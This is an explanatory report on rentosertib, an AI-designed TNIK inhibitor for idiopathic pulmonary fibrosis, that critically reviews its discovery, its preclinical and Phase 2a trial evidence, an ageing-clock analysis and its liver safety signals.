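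### What TNIK does in a cell

TNIK, short for TRAF2- and NCK-interacting kinase, is named after two proteins that bind to it. A kinase attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, which changes what those proteins do. The phosphate comes from ATP, a molecule that sits in a pocket of the kinase. A drug that fills the pocket keeps ATP out and stops the kinase from working.

TNIK's best-understood role is in Wnt signalling, which helps to control how tissues grow and repair themselves. When Wnt proteins reach a cell, a protein called β-catenin builds up inside it, enters the nucleus and joins another protein, TCF4. In *Structural Insight into TNIK Inhibition*, Kukimoto-Niino, Shirouzu and Yamada (2022) explain that TNIK binds to both proteins and attaches a phosphate to TCF4. The complex switches on a set of genes. In *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, Novara, Chirulli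 and colleagues (2026) report that Wnt signalling in the lung makes fibroblasts multiply and turn into myofibroblasts, which deposit collagen. Blocking TNIK should therefore weaken one of the signals that cause scar tissue to form.

The growth signal TGF-β uses another route. It binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, and the receptor attaches phosphates to two proteins, Smad2 and Smad3. These join a third, Smad4, move into the nucleus and switch on the genes for collagen and other scar proteins. TNIK's effect on this route is less clear. *A Novel Aminothiazole KY-05009 with Potential to Inhibit Traf2- and Nck-Interacting Kinase* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2014) reports that an earlier TNIK blocker reduced Smad2 activation in lung cancer cells exposed to TGF-β. But it also cites evidence that TNIK can inhibit Smad proteins, in which case blocking TNIK might increase their activity. The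 effect may be indirect, since the Wnt and TGF-β routes reinforce each other.

According to *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Carriera, Lipsi and colleagues, 2026), TNIK also activates the JNK pathway, which promotes myofibroblasts, and helps regulate NF-κB, which promotes inflammation. It may also affect YAP and TAZ, two proteins through which cells respond to the stiffness of their surroundings. If so, blocking TNIK could weaken the loop in which stiff scar tissue causes more scarring, but much of the evidence for this comes from a computer simulation.

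The approved drugs act on other targets. Nintedanib blocks growth factor receptors, pirfenidone reduces the production of TGF-β, and nerandomilast inhibits the enzyme PDE4B. Rentosertib could therefore, in principle, add to the effect of any of them.

Blocking TNIK could cause harm because the lung needs some of the signals it carries. Tian and colleagues point out that Wnt signalling supports repair of the air sacs, so a drug that suppresses it for years might also hinder healing. Blocking the enzyme also doesn't always block the Wnt signal. Kukimoto-Niino and colleagues describe a family of compounds that inhibited TNIK strongly but had much less effect on Wnt-driven genes. They suggest that TNIK also serves as a scaffold that holds β-catenin and TCF4 together, and that a drug may have to change the enzyme's shape to disrupt this. When Insilico Medicine published its laboratory work in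 2024, it had only a computer prediction of how rentosertib sits in TNIK's pocket, so experiments in cells are a better guide to what the drug does.

### How Insilico Medicine found the target

The company used PandaOmics, its own software for ranking possible drug targets. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the main report of the laboratory work. They gave the software 15 public gene-activity datasets from IPF studies, 11 from lung tissue and 4 from blood. The software combined these with maps of how proteins interact and with text from publications, grant applications and trial records. It then scored each gene by several methods and merged the scores into a ranked list.

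The team narrowed the list to kinases and certain receptors, favouring targets that were new to the disease and that a small molecule could reach. TNIK ranked first among the five leading candidates. Ren and colleagues call this an unbiased identification, which is a stretch because the team chose which kinds of protein to consider rather than ranking all human genes.

The researchers tested the method by training it on data published before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies would later pursue. This measures how well the software predicts the industry's interest, not how well it finds targets that help patients. The difference matters in IPF because most of the targets that companies pursued did not lead to a treatment.

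In a separate dataset, from the lungs of 32 people with IPF and 28 without, the TNIK gene was more active in myofibroblasts and a few other cell types from the scarred lungs. This is consistent with a role in scarring, but the disease could also have made the gene more active.

### What was new, and what researchers already knew

TNIK was already an established cancer target. It helps drive many colorectal tumours, in which Wnt signalling is permanently switched on. In *TNIK inhibition abrogates colorectal cancer stemness*, Masuda, Uno and colleagues (2016) reported the first oral TNIK blocker and noted that mice without the TNIK gene resist chemically induced colon tumours.

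Kim and colleagues had already suggested in 2014 that drugs blocking TNIK might treat fibrosis. They were testing their own TNIK blocker in a study of how TGF-β makes lung cancer cells lose their attachments and become mobile, and a similar change may contribute to scarring. PandaOmics drew on the scientific literature, so earlier work of this kind may have helped TNIK's ranking. The new step was to propose TNIK as a treatment target in IPF, develop a drug against it and give that drug to patients.

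### How the molecule was designed

A second program, Chemistry42, generated the candidate molecules using the shape of TNIK's ATP pocket, which came from crystal structures that other researchers had published. The team required each molecule to form a hydrogen bond with a particular point in the pocket and to have a water-repelling part that reached into a cavity behind it. Many kinases have similar ATP pockets but differ more in the areas around them, so a molecule that fills the cavity is less likely to block other kinases.

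Thirty generative models then generated structures in parallel and shared their scores. The program penalised molecules that would be hard to make or were unlikely to have the properties a drug needs. Chemists synthesised some of the molecules and tested them against the enzyme.

The early compounds blocked TNIK at low concentrations, but liver extracts broke them down quickly, they barely dissolved in water, and they interfered with the liver enzymes that process many other medicines. A further round of design and testing fixed enough of these problems to produce rentosertib.

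In 2025 Insilico Medicine described the target and the drug design as "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence". The company's earlier statement, *A Phase 2 Readout Generates Excitement* (2024), is closer to the published account in saying that the chemistry software "aided our medicinal chemists and biologists". People chose the disease, set the filters, decided what the molecules should look like, gave the models feedback, made the compounds and ran all the experiments. According to the company's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery*, a companion article to the 2024 paper, the journal's reviewers had the team tone down the AI component.

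The company reports that it chose TNIK in 2019 and about 18 months later, in February 2021, selected a preclinical candidate, the molecule for the safety studies that precede human trials. It puts the industry average at two and a half to four years from the start of a project. Eighteen months is fast for a new target, though the comparison is the company's own, and its accounts differ on whether the main animal experiments came before or after it selected the molecule.

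The time saved is modest compared with the time clinical testing takes. The first volunteers received rentosertib in November 2021, and the Phase 3 trial began dosing patients nearly five years later. The way a drug was discovered does not shorten a 52-week trial.

### Experiments in cells

Ren and colleagues first checked how selective the drug was by testing it against 430 kinases at a high concentration, then measuring its potency against the 42 it affected most. TNIK was the most sensitive, and 31 nanomolar (nM) of the drug halved TNIK's activity.

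The drug blocked several other kinases at concentrations below 1,000 nM, including TGFBR1, part of the receptor through which TGF-β acts. Some of rentosertib's effect on scarring could therefore come from blocking the TGF-β receptor directly. This might make the drug more effective, but Tian and colleagues warn that broad, prolonged suppression of TGF-β carries safety risks because the signal also helps regulate immunity.

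The most relevant cell experiment used lung fibroblasts from three people with IPF and three healthy donors. The researchers added rentosertib, waited an hour, and then added TGF-β to turn the cells into myofibroblasts. After three days they measured α-SMA, a protein that marks the change. Rentosertib halved the response at concentrations of 50 to 79 nM in the patients' cells and 79 to 320 nM in the healthy donors' cells. The drug did not kill the cells at these concentrations, so it was not reducing α-SMA simply by killing them.

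In another test, on cells from the lining of the airways, rentosertib worked at much lower concentrations than nintedanib. That alone does not make it a better drug, because doctors can give a less potent drug at a higher dose if patients tolerate it.

To test whether TNIK itself was responsible, the team used short pieces of RNA to reduce the amount of the enzyme in lung cancer cells. This produced many of the same changes as the drug, including less Smad2 activation after exposure to TGF-β. This is good evidence that TNIK contributes to the response, at least in these cells, but it can't show how much of the drug's effect comes from inhibiting TNIK rather than the other kinases.

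### Experiments in animals

In the main animal test, researchers injured the lungs of eight-week-old male mice by putting a single dose of bleomycin, a cancer drug, into their windpipes. From day 7 the mice received rentosertib at one of three doses, nintedanib, or a dummy treatment, and the researchers examined their lungs on day 28. The scarred area was more than 50% smaller on the lowest dose of rentosertib than on the dummy treatment, and more than 75% smaller on the two higher doses. An indirect measure of lung function, calculated from the animals' breathing pattern, also improved.

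These effects are large, but nintedanib did about as well, with no statistically significant differences between the two drugs in scarring or lung function. In patients, nintedanib only roughly halves the loss of FVC, so the mouse results give no particular reason to expect more from rentosertib.

The team also gave mice low doses of rentosertib and pirfenidone together, and the combination had the strongest effect on every measure. This supported the hope that rentosertib would add to existing treatment, but only trials in patients can show whether it does.

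| Model | Start of treatment | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, bleomycin in the lungs | 7 days after injury | Scarred area down by more than 50% to 75% |
| Rats, bleomycin in the lungs (inhaled drug) | About 7 days after injury | FVC improved at all four doses; less scarring at the two highest |
| Mice, blocked ureter (kidney scarring) | Day of surgery | Less scarring on stained tissue; total collagen fell only at the two higher doses |
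| Rats, bleomycin under the skin | 30 minutes before each injection | Less collagen |

Ren and colleagues also gave rentosertib to mice whose lungs they had inflamed with a bacterial toxin, and it lowered levels of several inflammatory proteins more than the steroid dexamethasone did. They present this as a second benefit, but it may not help much in IPF, where drugs that suppress inflammation have failed.

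Nearly all of this work comes from Insilico Medicine and laboratories it hired. Wan, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway*. They irradiated the chests of mice and found less scarring in those given KY-05009, the TNIK blocker from the 2014 cancer study. But they examined only four animals per group at each time point and gave the drug immediately after the radiation.

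### Why the animal results predict little

IPF develops over years, mostly in people over 60, from injuries that nobody can identify. The mice were young adults with a single chemical injury, and the experiment lasted four weeks. Young mice also tend to clear much of the scarring from a single dose of bleomycin without treatment, whereas patients do not recover. A drug can therefore do well in this model by dampening the response to a fresh injury or speeding up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

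Treatment also began too early in these experiments. The lung experiments started it a week after the injury, while scar tissue was still forming, and the skin experiment and fibroblast tests started it beforehand. These designs show whether a drug can prevent scarring, but patients need one that works after scarring is well established.

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist not involved in the work, told Saintsing in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that despite its new software, Insilico Medicine had relied on the same pathways, datasets and animal models as the rest of the industry. He said "that industry standard has failed to produce a new therapeutic in 14 years". He overstates the failure, since the FDA approved nintedanib in 2014 and nerandomilast in 2025. But most candidates tested in patients in that time had also looked good in animals, and most failed in later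 trials.

Cruwys was more hopeful about the target, because TNIK takes part in several scarring pathways. Novara and colleagues argue that drugs aimed at a single pathway tend to disappoint in IPF because other pathways compensate. A drug that weakens several pathways at once might avoid this, but it could also cause more side effects.

The animal studies showed that rentosertib reaches the lungs when swallowed and affects scarring at doses mice tolerate. A drug that failed these tests would have been a poor candidate for patients, but many drugs that pass them still don't work in people, so the results are only weak evidence that rentosertib will.

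### Trials in healthy volunteers

Human testing began in Australia, where eight healthy people received 100 micrograms of rentosertib into a vein so that researchers could see how the body handles the drug. The dose was far too small to have an effect.

A Phase 1 trial in New Zealand followed in 2022, with 78 healthy volunteers. Forty took a single dose of 10 to 120 mg or a placebo. Another 24 took 30, 60 or 120 mg or a placebo once a day for a week, and the other 14 were in a drug interaction study. Blood levels peaked one to two hours after a dose on an empty stomach and then fell by half roughly every 7 to 12 hours. The drug did not build up over the week of daily doses. A high-fat meal lowered the peak level by more than a third but total exposure by only about 14%.

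Side effects were mild and included headache, inflamed veins and traces of blood in the stool. No volunteer had a serious adverse event. A second Phase 1 trial, in China, gave similar results at up to 90 mg twice a day for a week. Seven participants in that trial, five on the drug and two on placebo, had flu-like illnesses, which the researchers attributed to the country's COVID-19 wave at the time.

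These results justified testing the drug in patients, but they are weak evidence of safety. Only six people took each dose in the week-long part of the New Zealand trial. If a side effect occurs in one person in ten, there is a better than even chance that none of the six would have it. The volunteers were also healthy and took no antifibrotic, and a week is too short to reveal harms that develop over months of treatment.

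## What did the Phase 2a trial find about lung function?

In GENESIS-IPF, patients who took 60 mg of rentosertib once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL of FVC over 12 weeks, while patients on placebo lost 20.3 mL. That difference of nearly 120 mL would be large if the drug caused it, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the result is barely compatible with the drug having no effect.

### How the trial worked

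Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Twenty-two centres in China enrolled 71 patients over nine months from June 2023, and the last patient finished in August 2024. In the double-blind trial, researchers randomly assigned patients to placebo or to rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. About half of the participants were already taking an antifibrotic and, as Novara and colleagues note, continued with it.

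The primary outcome was safety, measured as the share of patients with at least one adverse event during treatment. FVC was one of several secondary outcomes. The others included DLCO, a cough questionnaire, the distance patients could walk in six minutes, acute exacerbations and drug levels in the blood.

GENESIS-IPF was designed mainly to test safety and was too small to measure changes in FVC well. The published confidence intervals imply that the changes in individual patients had a standard deviation of about 180 mL, far more than the 50 mL or so that an untreated patient might lose in 12 weeks. With that much variation, researchers need about 50 patients per group, roughly three times as many as GENESIS-IPF had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 100 mL.

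All the participants were in China. Insilico Medicine considers them similar to IPF patients elsewhere, based on their scans and clinical data, citing a British patient group as a comparison. That is plausible, but a second trial would be a better check. The company has run one in the United States with a similar design and a planned 60 patients. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983*, which tracks whether the trial reports its results on time, lists a completion date of February 2026 and a legal reporting deadline of February 2027. The page showed no results as of late March 2026.

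### The change in FVC

| Group | Patients | Total daily dose | Mean FVC change at week 12 (95% CI) | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | None | −20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6) | |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 30 mg | −27.0 mL | −6.7 mL |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 60 mg | +19.7 mL | +40.0 mL |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 60 mg | +98.4 mL (10.9 to 185.9) | +118.7 mL |

The differences in the last column are simple subtractions. The paper's abstract gives the changes in the 60 mg and placebo groups but no estimate of the difference between them, which is the most important number.

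The interval for the 60 mg group runs from a gain of 10.9 mL to a gain of 185.9 mL. It excludes zero, so the change from baseline was statistically significant, and the average FVC of these patients probably did rise. This does not establish that rentosertib caused the rise. Even on placebo, patients can blow harder on later tests with practice, and a poor first reading leaves room to improve.

The relevant comparison is therefore between the placebo and 60 mg groups, and the top of the placebo group's confidence interval overlaps the bottom of the 60 mg group's.

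The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the difference. The margin of error is 87.5 mL for the 60 mg group and about 96 mL for the placebo group. When two groups are independent, the margin for the difference between them is approximately the square root of the sum of the two squared margins:

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

A slightly more exact calculation that accounts for the combined number of patients gives about 125 mL. The placebo-adjusted difference is therefore 118.7 mL, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +245 mL, which just includes zero. On these numbers, a benefit is considerably more likely than harm, but it could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the reported figure. Adjusting for each patient's starting FVC might narrow the interval somewhat.

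Coverage of the trial has often missed this distinction. When the first results came out, *Novel, AI-Procured ISM001-055 Demonstrates Great Promise for Treatment of IPF* (Munz, 2024) reported "significant gains compared to placebo" in the highest-dose group. The figures in the later paper do not support that claim if "significant" means statistically significant. Insilico Medicine listed the 98.4 mL gain among the main points of its July 2026 announcement of the Phase 3 trial, without the placebo result beside it.

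The headline result also calls for caution because it comes from the best performing of three regimens compared with placebo. If none of the three worked, the chance that at least one would appear significantly different from placebo would be up to about 14%, rather than the 5% for a single comparison. The calculation above does not adjust for this.

### Two groups took 60 mg a day

FVC rose by 19.7 mL in patients who took 30 mg twice a day, about 79 mL less than in those who took 60 mg once a day. Both groups received the same total daily dose, although reports of the trial usually call 60 mg once a day the highest dose.

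Peak blood levels may explain the difference between the 60 mg once-daily and 30 mg twice-daily groups. A single 60 mg dose produced a peak two to three times as high as either 30 mg regimen. If rentosertib works only above a certain concentration, one high peak a day could do more than two lower ones. Nobody can tell from this trial whether that is so, and chance is at least as good an explanation, since the difference is well within the variation expected with 18 patients in each group.

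If the total daily dose matters but its timing doesn't, it makes sense to combine the two groups. Their average gain was about 59 mL, or 79 mL better than placebo, which is a smaller benefit than the headline result suggests. The interval for that difference would also include zero if FVC varied about as much in the twice-daily group as in the others.

Insilico Medicine (2025) described the improvement in FVC as "dose-dependent". The three averages rise in the expected order, which is mildly encouraging. But the lowest-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group, and the largest increase was between two groups that received the same total daily dose. The groups were also small, and three dosing regimens with identical effects would produce averages in that order about one time in six.

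### One patient may account for much of the uncertainty

Of the two participants whose FVC readings differed by more than 600 mL before treatment began, one was in the placebo group and the other took 30 mg of rentosertib once a day. A patient's FVC is unlikely to change that much in a few weeks, so at least one reading in each pair was probably wrong. If the baseline was wrong, the patient's apparent change over the trial would be wrong by a similar amount.

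In a group of 17, a 600 mL error in one patient moves the average by 35 mL, which is more than the loss reported for the placebo group. Insilico Medicine therefore presented the FVC results with and without these two patients.

The exclusion may also explain why the placebo result differs between the first announcement and the final paper. In November 2024, when the trade publication GEN covered the first results, the company put the average change on placebo at −62.3 mL. The paper published the following June gave −20.3 mL. The figure for the 60 mg group was 98.4 mL both times. The company's 2025 announcement does not mention the difference in the placebo figures.

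The 2024 figure probably left out the placebo patient with the unstable baseline. If 17 patients changed by an average of −20.3 mL, and the average without one of them was −62.3 mL, that patient must have gained about 650 mL. A baseline reading more than 600 mL too low would produce an apparent gain of about this size. Removing the other patient could likewise have turned the small loss in the 30 mg once-daily group into a small gain, which would explain GEN's statement that all doses improved FVC.

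If this reconstruction is right, excluding that patient would increase the advantage of 60 mg once a day over placebo from 119 to about 161 mL. The placebo results would also be much less scattered, because one extreme value caused most of their spread. By the same rough method as before, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 65 to 255 mL, which excludes zero.

It is reasonable to distrust a baseline that is off by 600 mL, so a real effect is somewhat more likely than the main analysis implies. It was still right to keep every patient in that analysis, because researchers who drop patients after the fact can easily, without meaning to, drop those whose results are inconvenient. The other groups may also contain smaller measurement errors that nobody flagged. Whether this trial shows a statistically clear benefit seems to depend on one patient's first breathing test,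 and only a larger trial can fix that.

### Patients who stopped early

Some patients did not finish the 12 weeks. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the adverse events that most often made them stop. Their missing results matter because the patients who remained may be the ones who were doing well.

One analysis that Insilico presented fills in the missing FVC values by multiple imputation. This method predicts each missing value from the patient's other data and from patients who completed the trial, repeats the prediction many times with random variation, and combines the results. It assumes that the data are "missing at random", meaning that patients who left would have fared like otherwise similar patients who stayed.

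That assumption may be wrong for people who leave because a drug makes them ill. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of the 18 patients in the 60 mg group had missing results. If they gained as much as the rest, the group's average would stay at 98 mL. If each had instead lost 100 mL, the average would be about 65 mL, a third less than the apparent gain.

### Patients with and without background therapy

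The gain in the 60 mg group came mostly from patients who took no other antifibrotic. Their FVC rose by an average of 187.8 mL. Patients in the group who also took nintedanib or pirfenidone had no clear change in FVC.

Insilico Medicine described the trend as similar in both sets of patients, with those on the drug improving on average and those on placebo declining. That description is generous, because if the 60 mg group was split evenly and nine patients gained an average of 187.8 mL, the other nine gained an average of only about 9 mL. A less even split would change that figure, but the two subgroups would still look quite different.

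The subgroups are too small to show whether the difference is real. If nine patients varied as much as the whole 60 mg group, their average would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 135 mL. The placebo patients were divided in the same way, so every comparison between drug and placebo involves only a handful of people. The company also says the numbers are too low and larger trials are needed.

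Rentosertib may do less when combined with nintedanib or pirfenidone because those drugs also restrain fibroblasts, leaving less for rentosertib to do. One drug can also lower the blood level of another, as pirfenidone does with nerandomilast. But chance could produce a similar difference between two groups of about nine patients. This matters because many patients would add rentosertib to their existing treatment, and GENESIS-IPF offers little evidence that they would benefit.

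*ERS Congress 2025*, a report on the European Respiratory Society's annual meeting, also presents the subgroup figure as if it were the main result. It states that "the treatment group" gained 188 mL, compared with a loss of 20 mL on placebo. The first number almost certainly comes from the patients in the 60 mg group who took no background therapy, and the second from the whole placebo group. The comparison nearly doubles the apparent effect and leaves out the fact that two of the three rentosertib groups did much worse.

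### Cough, gas exchange and walking

The best result after FVC was for cough. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*, cough scores were 2 points better with 60 mg once a day than with placebo, and there was no meaningful improvement at the other doses.

The trial used the Leicester Cough Questionnaire, in which patients rate how cough affects them physically, mentally and socially. Total scores range from 3 to 21, and higher is better. In people with chronic cough from other causes, researchers generally treat a change of about 1.3 points as large enough for patients to notice. A two-point improvement would therefore be worthwhile, particularly since the approved drugs have done so little for symptoms.

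The evidence for this improvement is weak, however. Neither Fierce Biotech's report nor the account from the lead hospital, Peking Union Medical College Hospital (PUMCH), gives a confidence interval, and the improvement again appeared in only one of the two groups that took 60 mg a day. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) lists better cough symptoms and a 2-point gain in quality of life as separate benefits, but these are probably the same measurement, because the cough questionnaire is a quality-of-life score.

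The abstract by Xu and colleagues lists DLCO and walking distance as secondary outcomes but reports no result for either, and the 2025 announcements from the company and the hospital don't mention them. A clear improvement would have been good publicity, so there probably wasn't one. That would not count heavily against the drug, because both measures are variable and 12 weeks is a short time in which to change them. But if FVC rose because the lungs had become healthier, we would hope to see gas exchange improve as well, and the trial was too small to settle whether it did.

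### Proteins in the blood

The researchers took blood samples during the trial and measured about 3,000 proteins in them. They wanted to see whether rentosertib affected scarring in patients as it had in cells and animals.

COL1A1, a building block of the most common type of collagen, is the protein that has attracted the most interest. Its level fell over 12 weeks in all three rentosertib groups, with the largest fall in the group that took 60 mg once a day. Patients with larger falls in COL1A1 tended to have larger gains in FVC. In the 60 mg group, two other proteins associated with scarring, MMP10 and FAP, also fell, while IL-10, which dampens inflammation, rose.

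These results are encouraging because they suggest that rentosertib causes changes in the body in the direction that the laboratory work predicted. But the test did not include TNIK, so the proteins can't show how strongly the drug blocked its target in patients, or whether the changes came from blocking TNIK or one of the other kinases that the drug affects.

Blood tests cannot establish Insilico Medicine's suggestion that the build-up of scar tissue "was reduced or even reversed" in patients who responded. Bone and skin contain the same type of collagen as the lungs, so the level in the blood doesn't reflect the lungs alone. A fall in that level could also mean that patients were making less new collagen, not that they had less existing scar. The researchers would have needed lung tissue or detailed scans to tell the difference, and the trial did not collect tissue samples.

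The correlation with FVC is weak evidence too. Some patients' disease will have been less active than others' during those 12 weeks whatever they took, and less active disease could lead to both less collagen and better FVC. Also, in a search through 3,000 proteins, about 150 would pass the usual 5% test by chance unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

The company also proposes using COL1A1 to predict who will respond best to the drug. But the correlation involves the change in COL1A1 between the start of the trial and week 12, and by then doctors can measure the patient's FVC directly. To help choose patients for treatment, a marker would have to predict response before treatment starts, or at least soon after.

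Patients can't feel the levels of these proteins, and nobody has shown that lowering them with a drug prolongs life or reduces exacerbations. Yang and colleagues, who summarised the FVC and protein results in October 2026, still regard the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

### The ageing-clock study

In September 2026, an analysis of the same blood samples made headlines again, this time about ageing. In *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico Medicine's founder and co-chief executive, used the samples to estimate whether rentosertib had made patients biologically younger.

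An ageing clock is a statistical model that estimates a person's age, or their risk of death, from the levels of certain proteins in their blood. Researchers train it on blood from many people. If someone's estimate falls during treatment, their blood now more closely resembles that of a younger or healthier person.

The study applied six such clocks to samples from 42 of the 71 participants, with 9 to 11 people in each group. All six shifted towards a younger age in patients on rentosertib, while the placebo group changed little. The clearest shift came at week 4. In the group that took 60 mg once a day, the clocks trained to estimate age gave reductions of 2.71 to 3.46 years, according to *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026). The levels of 326 proteins also changed in patients on the drug, compared with 2 in those on placebo.

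Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. Six clocks, three doses and three time points gave 54 comparisons, of which 21 were statistically significant. When the researchers randomly shuffled the patients' results, on average fewer than one comparison was significant. The shuffling also addresses one reviewer's objection that the six clocks are not independent because they share many of the same proteins.

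The meaning of the shift is much less clear. The reviewers' main objection was that IPF itself makes blood look older, so a drug that improved the disease would lower the clocks' age estimates without affecting ageing. That would be good for someone with IPF, and arguably better than a general effect on ageing. However, the clock results don't support this explanation particularly well either.

Patients who took 30 mg twice a day had the strongest clock results, with 9 significant comparisons, against 7 for 60 mg once a day and 5 for 30 mg once a day. But FVC barely rose in the twice-daily group. Across patients, the change in estimated age was only weakly related to the change in FVC. In an early reply to reviewers, Zhavoronkov acknowledged that the clocks trained to predict death did not detect an effect in the 60 mg once-daily group, which had the largest gain in FVC.

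Zhavoronkov first took the mismatch as a sign that rentosertib acts on ageing separately from its effect on scarring, and suggested that steadier drug levels might explain the better clock results with two doses a day. To explain the FVC results, high peaks would have to work better than steady levels. Both could be true, since the drug might do different things at different concentrations. But nobody had predicted either, and one reviewer pointed out that noise in a small study could produce the same pattern.

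A third possibility is that the drug lowers the clocks' age estimates without making patients healthier or younger. Some clocks may use proteins such as COL1A1 in their calculations. If so, a drug that lowered COL1A1 would lower the estimated age regardless of what happened to the patient.

The effect also did not grow with time. Öz describes a plateau after week 4, while the reviewers noted that several clocks had moved partway back to their starting values by week 12. Most of the changes in individual proteins lasted, so the researchers suspect that a limitation of the clocks explains this pattern. The week-4 result may also have been partly due to chance.

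The choice of patients is another weakness. The study included only people who had completed the trial, given their exact age and agreed to this use of their samples. It therefore left out anyone who stopped because of side effects, and their blood might have looked worse. Removing the six participants who stayed in the trial despite more severe adverse events did not change the main pattern, but this check cannot account for the patients who left.

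The researchers removed or softened their claims about rejuvenation during review, and one reviewer wrote that they had met the objections "mainly by backtracking on their claims". An earlier version's title said that the trial data showed "Attenuation of Aging Signatures". The published version presents the work mainly as a template for using ageing clocks in clinical trials.

Researchers can use an ageing clock in place of a real health outcome only after showing that a treatment changes the clock and that this change accounts for the benefit to patients. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise*, a 2025 analysis of ageing clocks in older adults, sets out this test. It drew on a trial of 2,157 people that had also recorded cancers and early signs of frailty, so the researchers could at least compare the clocks with outcomes that mattered to the participants. GENESIS-IPF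 was too small and too short for such a comparison.

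## What harms appeared in the Phase 2a trial?

Liver problems were the most important harm in GENESIS-IPF, and seven of the 71 patients stopped treatment because of them. In each of the two groups that took 60 mg of rentosertib a day, a third left before the end of the 12 weeks. Xu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the drug was "safe and well tolerated" and described the share of patients with any adverse event as similar in all four groups. That description is fair, but counting patients with any adverse event is a poor way to detect harm.

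### Similar totals, different events

An adverse event is any medical problem, from a cold to liver failure, that begins or gets worse after treatment starts, whatever the cause. The trial's primary outcome was the share of patients who had at least one. That share was 70.6% on placebo, 72.2% on 30 mg once a day, and 83.3% in both groups that took 60 mg a day. The groups were so small that the gap between 70.6% and 83.3% amounts to about two patients.

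Most people with IPF will have some medical problem in any three months, so a drug can only slightly raise the share of patients who have one. This measure also counts each patient once, so someone with only a cold counts the same as someone with a cold, diarrhoea and liver damage.

The trial's doctors judged at least one event to be related to treatment in 29.4% of patients on placebo and in 50.0% to 77.8% of patients in the rentosertib groups. Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, a draft of the document for its Hong Kong stock market listing, gives combined figures for the three doses.

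| Patients with at least one | Placebo (17) | Rentosertib, all doses (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event of any kind | 12 (70.6%) | 43 (79.6%) |
| Event judged related to treatment | 5 (29.4%) | 34 (63.0%) |
| Grade 3 (severe) event | 4 (23.5%) | 18 (33.3%) |
| Grade 3 event judged related | 1 (5.9%) | 9 (16.7%) |
| Serious event | 3 (17.6%) | 13 (24.1%) |
| Serious event judged related | 0 | 5 (9.3%) |
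| Event that led them to stop treatment | 2 (11.8%) | 10 (18.5%) |

The totals can be similar even when related events differ, because many patients would have had an unrelated event anyway. On placebo, 41% of patients had only events that the doctors considered unrelated to treatment, compared with 17% on rentosertib. If a patient catches a cold and then gets diarrhoea from the drug, the diarrhoea adds them to the count of patients with related events, but the cold had already put them in the total.

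Doctors can misjudge causes, as the five "related" cases on placebo suggest, but in a blinded trial such mistakes should affect all the groups about equally. If rentosertib made no difference, a gap as large as that between 29% and 63% would arise by chance only about one time in 40. This gap is the clearest statistical sign in the trial that the drug causes side effects. The gap may overstate them somewhat, because diarrhoea or an abnormal blood test could have led doctors to guess who was on the drug and blame it for other problems too.

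### Serious events

In 12 weeks, about a quarter of the patients on rentosertib had a serious adverse event, meaning one that kills or endangers a patient, leads to a hospital stay or causes lasting disability. About a third had a grade 3 event, which means a severe one on a separate scale. The placebo rates were nearly as high, so age and IPF itself probably account for much of this. Insilico Medicine's article on the trial equated serious with grade 3+ and reported "a low rate of serious AEs", but the rate was not low on either measure.

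Xu and colleagues make the narrower claim that serious treatment-related events were infrequent and comparable across groups. Five patients on rentosertib had such events, and none on placebo did. Because three-quarters of the participants took rentosertib, all five patients would be in the rentosertib groups about one time in four even if the drug had no effect on these events. The trial therefore can't show that the drug caused more of them or that the rates are the same.

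One patient taking 30 mg of rentosertib twice a day died. The investigators considered the death unrelated to the drug. A single death is not alarming, because roughly one would be expected among 71 patients in 12 weeks at the death rate of the placebo group in FIBRONEER-IPF.

### What happened to patients' livers

Doctors detect liver injury mainly by measuring ALT and AST, two enzymes that leak into the blood when liver cells are damaged. Small rises are common and usually harmless. Doctors worry more when bilirubin, a waste pigment that the liver clears, also rises, because this suggests the liver is not working properly. By a widely used rule of thumb, if a drug raises a patient's ALT or AST above three times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin above twice its upper limit, the patient has about a one in ten chance of dying or needing a liver transplant.

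Patients seldom feel the early stages of liver injury, so safety depends on regular blood tests. People starting nintedanib, for example, have a test before treatment, monthly for the first three months, and about every three months after that. Doctors generally pause the drug or lower the dose when liver enzymes exceed three times the upper limit of normal, and stop it if they exceed five times that limit or the patient develops symptoms such as jaundice.

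Buntz (2025) reports in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that seven patients stopped treatment because of "liver injury or dysfunction". In total, 12 patients stopped because of an adverse event. At least five of the seven must have been on rentosertib, since only two placebo patients stopped for any adverse event. Even if all seven were on rentosertib, chance alone would put them all in that group about 13% of the time.

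An earlier case makes it more likely that rentosertib itself raises liver enzymes. In the New Zealand trial, 14 healthy volunteers took 120 mg of rentosertib a day for two weeks to test for interactions with caffeine. One of them stopped because of a moderate rise in the liver enzyme ALT, according to Insilico Medicine's listing document. This volunteer did not have IPF and was not taking an antifibrotic, so neither could explain the rise. However, that part of the trial had no placebo group, and healthy volunteers sometimes have raised liver enzymes on placebo too.

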